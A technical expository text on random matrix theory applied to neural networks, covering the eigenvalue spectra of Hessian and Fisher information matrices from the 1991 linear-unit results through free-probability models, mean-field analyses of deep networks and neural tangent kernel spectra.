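Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, studied a unit that multiplies each of its $p$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. The derivative of its output with respect to the weights is the input vector $x$ itself. With squared error and $N$ training examples, the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix are therefore all equal to

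$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N x_i x_i^\top ,$$

whatever the weights are. If the inputs are independent with mean zero and variance $v$, this is exactly the matrix in the Marchenko-Pastur theorem, with $q = p/N$ and edges at $v(1 \pm \sqrt q)^2$. In a companion conference paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, the same three researchers simulated 200 inputs of $\pm 1$ and got histograms close to the predicted curve.

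The edges determine how long training takes. Gradient descent can't use a step much larger than $1/\lambda_{\max}$ without overshooting in the steepest direction, and with that step it needs about $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ iterations to make progress in the flattest one. Each iteration processes all $N$ examples. The number of example presentations per input is then about

$$\frac{1}{q}\left(\frac{1+\sqrt q}{1-\sqrt q}\right)^2 .$$

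This is infinite at $q = 1$, where the lower edge touches zero, and smallest at 5.83 examples per input. Beyond that point, adding examples increases the work per iteration by a larger factor than it reduces the number of iterations. When Le Cun and colleagues trained a unit with 100 inputs, training was slowest at one example per input and fastest between four and five.

Giving the inputs a non-zero mean $m$ adds one eigenvalue near $pm^2 + v$ but does not change the bulk. For a thousand inputs that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, this eigenvalue is about 250, while the bulk lies around 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each input removes the large eigenvalue. Le Cun and colleagues used this result to explain why networks train faster when their units' outputs lie between $-1$ and 1 rather than between 0 and 1.

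### Adding a second random matrix

With a hidden layer, the residual term of the Hessian is generally no longer zero. *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory* (Pennington and Bahri, 2017) approximates the spectrum of the full Hessian at critical points, where the gradient is zero. It splits the Hessian into $H = H_0 + H_1$, where $H_0$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix (here also the Fisher matrix, since the loss is squared error) and $H_1$ is the residual term.

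They assumed that $H_0$ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law with aspect ratio $\phi$, the ratio of parameters to data points. They also assumed that $H_1$ follows Wigner's semicircle law, the limiting spectrum of a symmetric matrix with independent entries. The semicircle has variance $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the loss at the critical point, which they call the energy. A higher loss means larger residuals, which widen the semicircle.

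Two spectra are not enough to determine the spectrum of a sum, which also depends on how the eigenvectors line up. Pennington and Bahri assumed that $H_0$ and $H_1$ are freely independent, which roughly means that the eigenvectors of one point in random directions relative to those of the other. Free independence does for large random matrices what ordinary independence does for random numbers, and it comes with its own rule of addition. Let $g(z)$ be the average of $1/(z-\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues, which is the Stieltjes transform with its sign reversed. The R-transform of a spectrum is the function $R$ that satisfies

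$$R(g(z)) + \frac{1}{g(z)} = z ,$$

and the R-transforms of freely independent matrices add. For the Marchenko-Pastur law with unit variance $R(s) = 1/(1-\phi s)$, and for the semicircle $R(s) = 2\epsilon s$. Putting their sum into the definition and clearing the fractions gives a cubic equation for $g$:

$$2\epsilon\phi\, g^3 - (2\epsilon + \phi z)\, g^2 + (z + \phi - 1)\, g - 1 = 0 .$$

The imaginary part of its solution gives the density of the Hessian's eigenvalues. For $\phi < 1$, the lowest eigenvalue is positive at low energy and reaches zero at the critical energy

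$$\epsilon_c = \frac{(1+u)(3-u)^3}{128}, \qquad u = \sqrt{1+8\phi},$$

which is about 0.0435 when $\phi = 1/4$. In this model, critical points below the critical energy are minima, and those above it have some directions in which the loss curves downwards.

At $\phi = 1/4$, $H_0$ alone has eigenvalues from 0.25 to 2.25, and at the critical energy the semicircle of $H_1$ extends from $-0.59$ to 0.59. If the eigenvectors for the smallest eigenvalues of $H_0$ and $H_1$ coincided, the sum would have an eigenvalue of $-0.34$. Under the addition rule, the eigenvectors of the two matrices are randomly oriented relative to each other, and the lowest eigenvalue of the sum is zero.

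Pennington and Bahri also predicted, and supported with simulations, that when few eigenvalues are negative, their number grows as the 3/2 power of the energy above $\epsilon_c$. The lower edge of the spectrum moves below zero in proportion to this excess energy, and the density rises from the edge as a square root. The area under the density curve below zero therefore grows as the 3/2 power of the excess.

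Pennington and Bahri tested free independence on a small trained network by comparing the spectrum of $H_0 + H_1$ with the spectrum after a random rotation of $H_1$. The rotation randomizes the orientation of $H_1$'s eigenvectors relative to those of $H_0$, so a large difference between the spectra would have ruled out free independence. The difference was small. This supports the addition rule but does not test whether $H_0$ follows the Marchenko-Pastur law. The Marchenko-Pastur assumption requires the entries of the network's Jacobian, the matrix of output derivatives, to be independent, and they acknowledged that the Jacobian's structure violates this.

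The effect of such assumptions is clearer in simpler models. Liao and Mahoney (2021), in *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models*, calculated the exact limiting Hessian spectrum for models with a single weight vector. The Hessian is $\frac1N \sum_i c_i x_i x_i^\top$, where $c_i$ is the second derivative of the loss on example $i$. In least squares, every $c_i$ is the same and the 1991 result applies. In most other cases, $c_i$ varies with the example, and the spectrum is close to neither the Marchenko-Pastur law nor the semicircle. Logistic regression on uniform features is one exception. Because $c_i$ depends on $x_i$, an outlier eigenvalue can also appear even when the inputs contain no signal direction.

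### Random weights and unlimited data

Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, calculated $H_0$ exactly instead of assuming a law for it. Their network has $n$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and $n$ outputs:

$$\hat y = W_2\, f(W_1 x) .$$

The activation function $f$ acts on each hidden unit separately. All $2n^2$ weights are independent Gaussians with variance $1/n$, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss is squared error. The Fisher matrix is $F = \mathbb{E}_x[J^\top J]$, where $J$ is the Jacobian. The calculation takes $n$ to infinity.

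The expectation is over all possible inputs, so $F$ is the Fisher matrix for an infinite dataset. It has no sampling noise and depends only on the weights. If the entries of $J$ were independent with equal variance, $F$ would be a multiple of the identity, because $\phi$ goes to zero as the dataset grows and the two Marchenko-Pastur edges meet. Any spread in the eigenvalues of $F$ must therefore come from the structure of the network and its random weights, and more data would not reduce it.

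The matrix has four blocks, for pairs of weights in the hidden layer, pairs in the output layer and mixed pairs. Write $h = W_1 x$ for the total inputs to the hidden units. For hidden-layer weights that connect input $b$ to unit $a$ and input $b'$ to unit $a'$, the entry is

$$(W_2^\top W_2)_{aa'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[f'(h_a) f'(h_{a'})\, x_b x_{b'}\right].$$

The Fisher matrix entry for a pair of output-layer weights, one connecting unit $d$ to output $c$ and the other connecting unit $d'$ to output $c'$, is $\mathbb{E}[f(h_d) f(h_{d'})]$ if $c = c'$ and zero otherwise.

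The entries of $W_2^\top W_2$ that link different hidden units are small, since two random columns of $W_2$ are nearly perpendicular. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, proved that the corresponding blocks of the hidden-layer Hessian shrink relative to the diagonal ones as one over the square root of the number of outputs. But each row of $W_2^\top W_2$ has $n$ of these small entries, and together they spread its eigenvalues from 0 to 4, following the Marchenko-Pastur law at $q = 1$. Without them, the matrix would be close to the identity, with every eigenvalue near 1.

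Pennington and Worah found the spectrum by the moment method. The average of the $k$-th powers of the eigenvalues, $m_k$, equals the trace of $F^k$ divided by the number of eigenvalues. Expanding the trace gives a sum over products of weights, most of which vanish or become negligible as $n$ grows. They matched the surviving terms to a family of planar graphs, counted the graphs, evaluated a Gaussian integral for each, and summed the moments into a Stieltjes transform.

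### The linear network

When $f(x) = x$ the calculation is short enough to do in full. Change the weights by small matrices $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$. To first order the output changes by $(W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 W_1)x$, and the mean squared length of this change over all inputs is

$$\left\| W_2 \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 W_1 \right\|^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared entries. This is the value of the Fisher matrix's quadratic form in the direction $(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$. The expression depends on $2n^2$ numbers only through an $n$-by-$n$ matrix, so at least half of the eigenvalues are zero. The zero directions leave the product $W_2W_1$ unchanged: multiplying $W_1$ by an invertible matrix and $W_2$ by its inverse has no effect on the output.

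By the Gram matrix identity, the other eigenvalues are those of the operation

$$M \;\mapsto\; W_2W_2^\top M + M\, W_1^\top W_1$$

on $n$-by-$n$ matrices $M$. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $W_2W_2^\top$ with eigenvalue $s$, and $w$ is an eigenvector of $W_1^\top W_1$ with eigenvalue $t$, then $M = uw^\top$ is an eigenvector of the operation with eigenvalue $s + t$. So the non-zero Fisher eigenvalues are all the sums of one eigenvalue from each layer. Each layer's eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law with $q = 1$ on $[0, 4]$, and the sums fill $[0, 8]$.

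The sums do not follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, because the two terms of the operation act on opposite sides of $M$ and share eigenvectors. If they were freely independent, their R-transforms would add to $2/(1-s)$, and the non-zero eigenvalues would follow a Marchenko-Pastur law between 0.17 and 5.83. Together with the zeros, this would be the plain law with $q = 2$ and unit variance. The two spectra are easy to confuse:

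| | Linear network's Fisher matrix | Marchenko-Pastur law, $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues at zero | half | half |
| Mean, $m_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| Second moment, $m_2$ | 3 | 3 |
| Third moment, $m_3$ | 11 | 11 |
| Fourth moment, $m_4$ | 46 | 45 |
| Range of the rest | 0 to 8 | 0.17 to 5.83 |

The spectra have the same mean and variance but different edges, although few eigenvalues lie near the edge at 8, where the density vanishes as the square of the distance to it. At a width of 128, Pennington and Worah found excellent agreement between simulated spectra and the exact curve.

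### Nonlinear networks

For a general activation function, three numbers determine the spectrum. With $x$ a standard Gaussian number,

$$\eta = \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2], \qquad \eta' = \mathbb{E}[f'(x)^2], \qquad \zeta = \left(\mathbb{E}[f'(x)]\right)^2 .$$

The theorem requires $\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0$. Under this condition, $\zeta$ is the part of the activation's variance that the best straight-line fit explains, $\eta - \zeta$ is the unexplained part, and $\eta' - \zeta$ is the variance of the activation's slope. Both differences are zero if $f$ is linear and positive otherwise.

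Pennington and Worah prove that as $n$ grows,

$$g(z) = \iint \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 - 2z}{2\zeta^2\, D(z)}\, d\mu_1(\lambda_1)\, d\mu_2(\lambda_2),$$

$$D(z) = (\eta-\zeta)(\eta'-\zeta) + \lambda_1(z - \eta + \zeta) + \lambda_2(z - \eta' + \zeta) - z^2 ,$$

where the first measure is

$$d\mu_1(\lambda_1) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{\eta' + 3\zeta - \lambda_1}{\lambda_1 - \eta' + \zeta}}\; d\lambda_1 \quad \text{on } [\eta'-\zeta,\ \eta'+3\zeta],$$

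and $\mu_2$ is the same with $\eta$ in place of $\eta'$. Substituting $\lambda_1 = \eta' - \zeta + \zeta s$ turns this into

$$d\mu_1 = \zeta \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\sqrt{\frac{4-s}{s}}\; ds \quad \text{on } [0, 4].$$

This is the Marchenko-Pastur density with $q = 1$ and unit variance, apart from a factor $\zeta$ that the $\zeta^2$ in the formula cancels. The substitution $\lambda_2 = \eta - \zeta + \zeta t$ puts $\mu_2$ in the same form. Both measures are therefore shifted and rescaled Marchenko-Pastur laws. They are the spectra of the hidden-layer and output-layer blocks of $F$ taken separately.

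The mixed block couples the two layers. In the new variables, the integrand is half the sum of $1/(z - r)$ over the two eigenvalues $r$ of the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} \eta' - \zeta & 0 \\ 0 & \eta - \zeta \end{pmatrix} + \zeta \begin{pmatrix} s & \sqrt{st} \\ \sqrt{st} & t \end{pmatrix}.$$

By the theorem, the Fisher spectrum is the distribution of both eigenvalues of this 2-by-2 matrix when $s$ and $t$ are drawn independently from the Marchenko-Pastur law. For a linear network, the first term is zero and $\zeta = 1$, so the eigenvalues are 0 and $s + t$, as before. The linear part of $f$ thus contributes a scaled copy of the linear network's Fisher matrix, while the nonlinear part adds one constant in the hidden-layer directions and another in the output-layer directions.

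Setting $s$ and $t$ to 0 or 4 gives the notable points of the spectrum. The lowest eigenvalue is $\eta - \zeta$, so every nonlinear network of this kind has a Fisher matrix without zero eigenvalues. The highest is

$$\lambda_{\max} = \tfrac12\left(\eta + \eta' + 6\zeta + \sqrt{(\eta'-\eta)^2 + 64\zeta^2}\right).$$

Pennington and Worah list these points for four activation functions, all scaled so that $\eta = 1$. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is also shifted to have mean zero. The last column follows from their formula for the first two moments.

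| Activation function | $\eta'$ | $\zeta$ | Lowest, $\eta - \zeta$ | $\eta' - \zeta$ | $\eta + 3\zeta$ | $\eta' + 3\zeta$ | Highest | $m_2/m_1^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Error function | 1.226 | 0.914 | 0.086 | 0.312 | 3.741 | 3.966 | 7.51 | 2.36 |
| Shifted ReLU | 1.467 | 0.733 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 3.200 | 3.667 | 6.377 | 1.74 |
| Best-conditioned function | 1.923 | 0.077 | 0.923 | 1.846 | 1.231 | 2.154 | 2.247 | 1.11 |

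The spectrum of the best-conditioned function splits into two separate pieces, from 0.92 to 1.23 and from 1.85 to 2.25. In every nonlinear case the density has sharp peaks at $\eta - \zeta$ and $\eta' - \zeta$. In Pennington and Worah's formula, these peaks come from the Marchenko-Pastur density for $q = 1$, which diverges at zero as an inverse square root. Eigenvalues therefore crowd around the two values without a fixed fraction landing exactly on them. Pennington and Worah describe the peaks as delta functions, which would require such a fixed fraction, but only the linear network has a true delta function, at zero.

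Simulations of small networks are least reliable at this lower end. For the error function, the spectra of networks with widths from 16 to 128 approached the infinite-width curve slowly for eigenvalues below about 0.5. A network of width 128 has 32,768 weights, so exact simulation soon requires a lot of computation as width grows.

### Conditioning and a single training step

The ratio $m_2/m_1^2$ measures how unequal the eigenvalues are. It equals 1 if they are all the same, and it does not change if the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. For this network it is

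$$\frac{m_2}{m_1^2} = \frac{2(\eta^2 + \eta'^2 + 4\zeta^2)}{(\eta + \eta')^2} .$$

It is also the number of parameters divided by the effective dimension of $F$, so a linear network with a ratio of 3 has an effective dimension of one third of its parameters. Unlike $\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$, the ratio stays finite when some eigenvalues are zero. The linear function has the highest ratio of all activation functions with mean zero. The lowest, $21/19$, belongs to

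$$f(x) = \frac{x + \sqrt6\,(x^2 - 1)}{\sqrt{13}} ,$$

which grows so fast for large inputs that it may be too unstable for real networks.

To test whether the ratio predicts anything about training, Pennington and Worah built a network of width 128 with random weights, computed its outputs on 131,072 random inputs, and added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.001. They used these noisy outputs as training targets for an identical copy of the network and measured how much one gradient step of optimal size lowered the copy's loss. Across two families of activation functions, one related to ReLU and one to the error function, the loss reduction closely followed the predicted ratio and was larger when the ratio was lower.

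A short calculation shows why. The residuals are pure noise with standard deviation $\tau$, so the gradient of the summed loss over $M$ examples has covariance $\tau^2 M F$, and the curvature is $MF$. The best step along a gradient $v$ lowers the loss by $(v^\top v)^2 / (2M\, v^\top F v)$. Replacing the numerator's $v^\top v$ and the denominator's $v^\top F v$ by their averages gives

$$\frac{\tau^2}{2}\,\frac{(\operatorname{tr} F)^2}{\operatorname{tr} F^2} = \frac{\tau^2 n^2}{m_2/m_1^2} .$$

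With the experiment's values, this is 0.0164 divided by the ratio, or about 0.0137 when the ratio is 1.2. The largest reductions in the ReLU family were about 0.013.

In this experiment, every residual is independent noise of the same size, so the covariance of the per-example gradients is exactly $\tau^2 F$. This covariance does not follow the plain Marchenko-Pastur law, even though the inputs are white noise, the weights are random and the labels contain nothing to learn beyond what the network already computes. A departure from the law in a real network is therefore not by itself evidence that the network has learned anything.

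The experiment covers a single step from a nearly optimal point and keeps the Gaussian weights that the theory assumes. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers (2018) doubted that weights would stay Gaussian with mean zero beyond the very start of training. Another wanted simulations that slightly violate the assumptions, to see how quickly the predictions become inaccurate.

### Ordinary ReLU and unequal layer sizes

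The theorem does not cover ordinary ReLU, because ReLU's output has a nonzero mean, $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. This mean produces one large eigenvalue for each output, of about $n/(2\pi)$, much as biased inputs do for the linear unit. At width 128 these eigenvalues are roughly 20, while the bulk for the shifted ReLU ends near 2.2 on the same scale. *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2018) showed that the largest Fisher eigenvalue can grow in proportion to the width in deep networks too.

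The square weight matrices also give the Marchenko-Pastur components $q = 1$, where the law is widest relative to its mean among cases in which no eigenvalues are forced to be zero. Two papers on ReLU networks with a single output cover a much wider hidden layer, with random hidden weights that stay fixed. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (2025) sets out that the Fisher matrix of the output weights is then the second moment of the hidden activities and does not depend on the output weights. *Approximating Simple ReLU Networks based on Spectral Decomposition of Fisher Information* (2025) uses the leading eigenvectors of this matrix to replace the network with a linear model of order $d^2$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of inputs, leaving out only 2.3% of the original.

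That figure matches the expansion of ReLU in polynomials. For Gaussian inputs, the constant part contributes 31.8% of ReLU's mean square, the linear part 50%, the quadratic part 15.9% and higher-degree parts the remaining 2.3%. When hidden units far outnumber $d^2$, the constant, linear and quadratic parts produce separate clusters of about 1, $d$ and $d^2/2$ eigenvalues, respectively. The eigenvalues from the linear part then form a narrow cluster, whereas they form a continuous Marchenko-Pastur bulk when the layers have equal widths.

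In such a network, nearly all the eigenvalues are close to zero, even with unlimited data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) reports the same for the Hessians of small trained networks. A large group of near-zero eigenvalues remains when examples far outnumber parameters, and also in the Hessian of the expected loss, so the rank limit from a finite dataset cannot explain them. Arjevani argues that random matrix models can't fully explain them either, because the same clusters appear in networks far too small for a large-matrix limit to apply. Arjevani instead traces them to hidden symmetries of a nearby network, in which many eigenvalues are exactly equal. The small differences between that network and the real one split these equal eigenvalues into the clusters and outliers seen after training.

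## Fisher spectra of wide and deep networks at initialisation

Pennington and Worah's theorem applies only to networks with a single hidden layer and an activation function with mean zero. For deeper networks with ordinary activation functions, Karakida and colleagues calculated the mean eigenvalue, the mean squared eigenvalue and the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix. They used mean-field theory, which works because averages over the units of a very wide random layer hardly depend on the individual weights.

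### Mean, spread and maximum

The network considered here has $L$ layers of weights, $n$ units in the input and in every hidden layer, and a small fixed number $c$ of outputs. The weights are independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$, the $N$ inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss is squared error.

The total input $u$ to a unit is a sum of many independent terms, so it is approximately Gaussian. For two different examples, the total inputs $u$ and $u^*$ are jointly Gaussian. Let $a_\ell$ be the mean squared activity in layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell^*$ the mean product of a unit's activities for the two examples. Then

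$$a_\ell = \mathbb{E}[f(u)^2], \qquad a_\ell^* = \mathbb{E}[f(u) f(u^*)],$$

where $u$ and $u^*$ have variance $\sigma_w^2 a_{\ell-1} + \sigma_b^2$ and covariance $\sigma_w^2 a_{\ell-1}^* + \sigma_b^2$. The recursion starts from $a_0 = 1$ and $a_0^* = 0$. A similar recursion runs backwards from the output for the derivatives of an output with respect to the units' total inputs:

$$b_\ell = \sigma_w^2\, b_{\ell+1}\, \mathbb{E}[f'(u)^2], \qquad b_\ell^* = \sigma_w^2\, b_{\ell+1}^*\, \mathbb{E}[f'(u) f'(u^*)], \qquad b_L = b_L^* = 1.$$

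The derivative with respect to a weight is a backward signal times an activity, so these numbers also give the inner products of whole gradients. The gradient of one output has squared length $(L-1)\kappa_1 n$, and the gradients for two different examples have inner product $(L-1)\kappa_2 n$, where

$$\kappa_1 = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} b_\ell\, a_{\ell-1}, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} b_\ell^*\, a_{\ell-1}^* .$$

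For large $n$, the three statistics are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{c\,\kappa_1}{n}, \qquad \text{mean square} = c(L-1)\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\kappa_2^2 + \frac{\kappa_1^2}{N}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\max} = (L-1)\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\kappa_2 + \frac{\kappa_1}{N}\right) n .$$

Doubling the width halves the mean eigenvalue, leaves the mean square unchanged and doubles the maximum. Since no eigenvalue is negative, most of them must be close to zero.

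The backward recursion originally relied on the false assumption that the forward and backward passes use independent weights. Greg Yang later proved this assumption unnecessary for activation functions whose derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial, as Karakida and colleagues note in a follow-up paper. In the original simulations, which used tanh, ReLU and linear networks with three layers of weights and 100 inputs, all three statistics approached their predicted values as the width increased.

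### Where the huge eigenvalues come from

With one output, the Gram matrix of the gradients has $(L-1)\kappa_1 n/N$ on its diagonal and $(L-1)\kappa_2 n/N$ everywhere else, apart from smaller random terms. Without these terms, the vector of all ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$, and any vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $(L-1)(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)n/N$. With $c$ outputs, each eigenvalue occurs $c$ times as often.

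All these eigenvalues would be equal if $\kappa_2$ were zero, so the largest exceeds the rest only if $\kappa_2$ is positive, that is, if gradients for unrelated examples point partly in the same direction. They do in most ordinary networks. ReLU activities are never negative, so the activities for any two inputs have a positive inner product, and a bias adds the same number to a unit's total input for every example. The leading eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix are the average gradients of the outputs. A linear unit whose inputs have a non-zero mean has a large eigenvalue for the same reason.

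As an example, take a ReLU network with $L = 3$, $n = 1000$, one output, 100 examples, $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0.1$. The recursions give:

| | $\ell = 0$ | $\ell = 1$ | $\ell = 2$ | $\ell = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_\ell$ | 1 | 1.05 | 1.10 | |
| $a_\ell^*$ | 0 | 0.360 | 0.580 | |
| $b_\ell$ | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $b_\ell^*$ | | 0.320 | 0.621 | 1 |

With $\kappa_1 = 1.575$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.401$, the cosine between the gradients of two examples is about 0.25. The network has about two million parameters, and the mean eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix is 0.0016. The largest eigenvalue is 826, another 99 average 23.5, and the rest are zero. If the gradients were white noise with the same total variance, the Marchenko-Pastur law would put all 100 non-zero eigenvalues within about 1.4% of 31.5.

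Most of the eigenvalues would stay near zero even with unlimited examples. The largest would still be about 803, and the sum of all two million would still be about 3,150. Since none is negative, at most about 3,150 of them could exceed 1.

The largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Near a minimum with zero loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between $-1$ and $1$, so the learning rate must be below $2/\lambda_{\max}$. With a momentum coefficient $\mu$, the limit is $2(1+\mu)/\lambda_{\max}$. In the example, the limit is 0.0024 without momentum and 0.0046 with $\mu = 0.9$, and it falls as the network gets wider or deeper.

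Karakida and colleagues tested the step-size limit on networks with four layers of weights and ten outputs. On artificial data, training diverged above the predicted limit, and narrow networks sometimes diverged below it. The limit was also a good estimate for one epoch of stochastic gradient descent on the MNIST digits, where the minimum need not have the random weights that the theory assumes. The MNIST test covers only the start of training, and choosing a step size for a whole run involves other considerations.

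### Softmax outputs and other versions of the matrix

In a softmax classifier, the Fisher matrix combines the gradients of different outputs with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities $g_1, \dots, g_c$. For each example these weights form a $c$-by-$c$ matrix $Q$, with $g_k(1-g_k)$ on the diagonal and $-g_k g_j$ elsewhere. The follow-up by Karakida and colleagues shows that the mean, mean square and maximum of the eigenvalues scale with width as they do for squared error, and that no eigenvalue exceeds its squared-error counterpart. But the large eigenvalues are no longer equal. By the paper's formulas, with many examples they are approximately $(L-1)\kappa_2 n$ times the eigenvalues of the average $Q$, which differ because a random network favours some classes over others.

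The paper counts $c$ outliers, one for each class, but there should be $c-1$ when there are many examples. Adding the same amount to every output leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the average $Q$ always has one zero eigenvalue.

The softmax Fisher matrix also changes during training, even in networks wide enough for the output gradients to stay almost constant. In a two-class network of width 2,000, the largest eigenvalue of the squared-error matrix did not change, while that of the softmax matrix fell towards zero as the predictions approached the labels. A learning-rate limit calculated at initialisation therefore does not apply at the end of training with cross-entropy loss.

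Practical natural-gradient methods, which rescale the gradient by an inverse Fisher matrix, often keep only the blocks that pair weights within a layer. This approximation still has eigenvalues of order $n$, because each block has its own. Amari, Karakida and Oizumi (2018), in *Fisher Information and Natural Gradient Learning of Random Deep Networks*, proved that even the blocks linking different units of the same layer have entries of order only $1/\sqrt n$. They warn that removing these entries still gives a matrix that poorly approximates the eigenvalues or the inverse of the full matrix, because many small entries add up.

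Subtracting the average output gradients does remove the outliers. The network does this if its last layer subtracts each output's mean over the examples, as batch normalisation does. In simulations with $N$ proportional to $n$, the largest remaining eigenvalue stayed of order 1. Subtracting the mean loss gradient is a different operation, because the loss gradient multiplies each output gradient by a residual. If the residuals are independent noise with mean zero, the mean loss gradient is close to zero, so subtracting it leaves the Fisher matrix's outliers in the gradient covariance.

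The follow-up also studies the network's sensitivity to changes in its inputs and hidden activities, rather than its parameters. The corresponding matrix has a mean eigenvalue of order $1/n$ and a largest eigenvalue that stays constant as the network widens.

### The neural tangent kernel as the dual of the Fisher matrix

The neural tangent kernel divided by $N$ is the Gram matrix used above, so it has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix for squared error. Their eigenvectors also correspond. An eigenvector of the kernel assigns a number to each example, and the matching Fisher eigenvector is the parameter change that alters the network's outputs on those examples in proportion to these numbers.

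This duality connects the Fisher spectrum with the speed of learning. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training, so with squared error and small steps, the part of the residual along each kernel eigenvector decays exponentially, at a rate equal to the learning rate times the matching Fisher eigenvalue. In the ReLU case above, the top eigenvector has the same entry for every example, so the network corrects the average error $826/23.5 \approx 35$ times faster than it fits any differences between examples.

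The eigenvalues depend on how the weights are parameterised. Studies of the kernel usually write each weight as $\sigma_w/\sqrt n$ times a parameter with unit variance. This shrinks the derivatives and, as Karakida and colleagues show, makes the eigenvalues independent of width. The largest eigenvalue of the kernel still grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the mean eigenvalue does not. The dependence of $\lambda_{\max}$ on width is therefore partly a matter of convention, but the gap between $\lambda_{\max}$ and the other eigenvalues does not depend on the choice of parameterisation.

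### Width in proportion to the number of examples

So far we have treated all the eigenvalues below the outliers as equal, but the random terms we left out of the Gram matrix spread them by a relative amount of order $\sqrt{N/n}$. This spread vanishes if the number of examples stays fixed while the width grows, but not if the two grow in proportion. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, derived the full limiting spectrum for the proportional case.

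They assume random Gaussian weights and a smooth activation function, scaled so that its output has mean zero and mean square 1 when its input is standard Gaussian. The network's inputs must have nearly equal length and be nearly perpendicular to one another, but their coordinates need not be independent.

The Marchenko-Pastur law enters through the hidden units. Fix the activities of one layer for all $N$ examples. Each unit in the next layer has its own independent weights, so its activities on the $N$ examples form one independent sample of an $N$-dimensional vector. The Gram matrix of that layer's activities is the sample covariance of these vectors, with examples as the dimensions and units as the samples. Its aspect ratio $q_\ell$ is $N$ divided by the width of layer $\ell$. For nearly perpendicular inputs, the true covariance is close to $(1-\zeta)I + \zeta K_{\ell-1}$, where $K_{\ell-1}$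 is the previous layer's Gram matrix and $\zeta$ is again the share of the activation's variance that a straight line explains. The spectrum $\mu_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ is therefore

$$\mu_\ell = \mathrm{MP}_{q_\ell}\big[(1-\zeta) + \zeta\,\mu_{\ell-1}\big],$$

where $\mathrm{MP}_q[\mu]$ is the generalised Marchenko-Pastur law for a true spectrum $\mu$. Each layer applies the law to the shifted and rescaled spectrum of the layer before it.

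The mean eigenvalue remains 1 throughout, and by the variance formula for the generalised law, the variance $v_\ell$ of the eigenvalues follows

$$v_\ell = \zeta^2 v_{\ell-1} + q_\ell .$$

The first term shrinks the differences inherited from the data, and the second adds noise because the layer has finitely many units. One of Fan and Wang's simulations uses 3,000 Gaussian inputs of 1,000 coordinates and five hidden layers of 6,000 arctangent units. In this simulation, $\zeta$ is about 0.956 and the variance rises from 3 to about 4. In a network of infinite width, the variance would fall.

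For a network with one output, the Gram matrix of the last hidden layer has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Fisher matrix of the output weights, up to a factor of $N$. This part of the Fisher matrix thus follows a generalised Marchenko-Pastur law. The full neural tangent kernel, for all the weights, has the same limiting spectrum as

$$r I + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \zeta^{L-1-\ell} K_\ell, \qquad r = \sum_{j=1}^{L-1}\left(\eta'^{\,j} - \zeta^{\,j}\right),$$

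where $\eta'$ is the mean squared slope of the activation function, $K_0$ is the Gram matrix of the inputs, and $r$ is positive for any nonlinear activation. The term $rI$ keeps the bulk of the kernel's spectrum away from zero. The matrices $K_\ell$ depend on one another, so Fan and Wang compute the spectrum of the sum with a further recursion, and they prove that its largest eigenvalue stays bounded.

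In the special case $\zeta = 0$, as for a cosine shifted to have mean zero, each layer's Gram matrix follows the plain Marchenko-Pastur law whatever the spectrum of the data, and the kernel follows the same law shifted up by $r$. The plain law can therefore fit well even when the inputs are far from white noise.

The theory closely matched the simulated Gaussian data. For 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it matched the last hidden layer's matrix but not the neural tangent kernel. It matched both after Fan and Wang removed the ten strongest principal components from the images. Natural images have large inner products with one another, which violates the theory's assumption that inputs are nearly perpendicular.

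The theory covers only random weights. When Fan and Wang trained a network with three hidden layers to reproduce the output of a single neuron, the bulk of both spectra widened and large outliers appeared. The top two eigenvectors of the last hidden layer's Gram matrix then accounted for 96% of the variance in the training labels.

### A single input

*The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* (Hayase and Karakida, 2020) uses one example and as many outputs as hidden units, so the number of output gradients grows with the width. The weight matrices are random orthogonal matrices instead of Gaussian ones. Dynamical isometry means that the network changes the length of a small input perturbation very little in any direction, which keeps gradients from vanishing or exploding.

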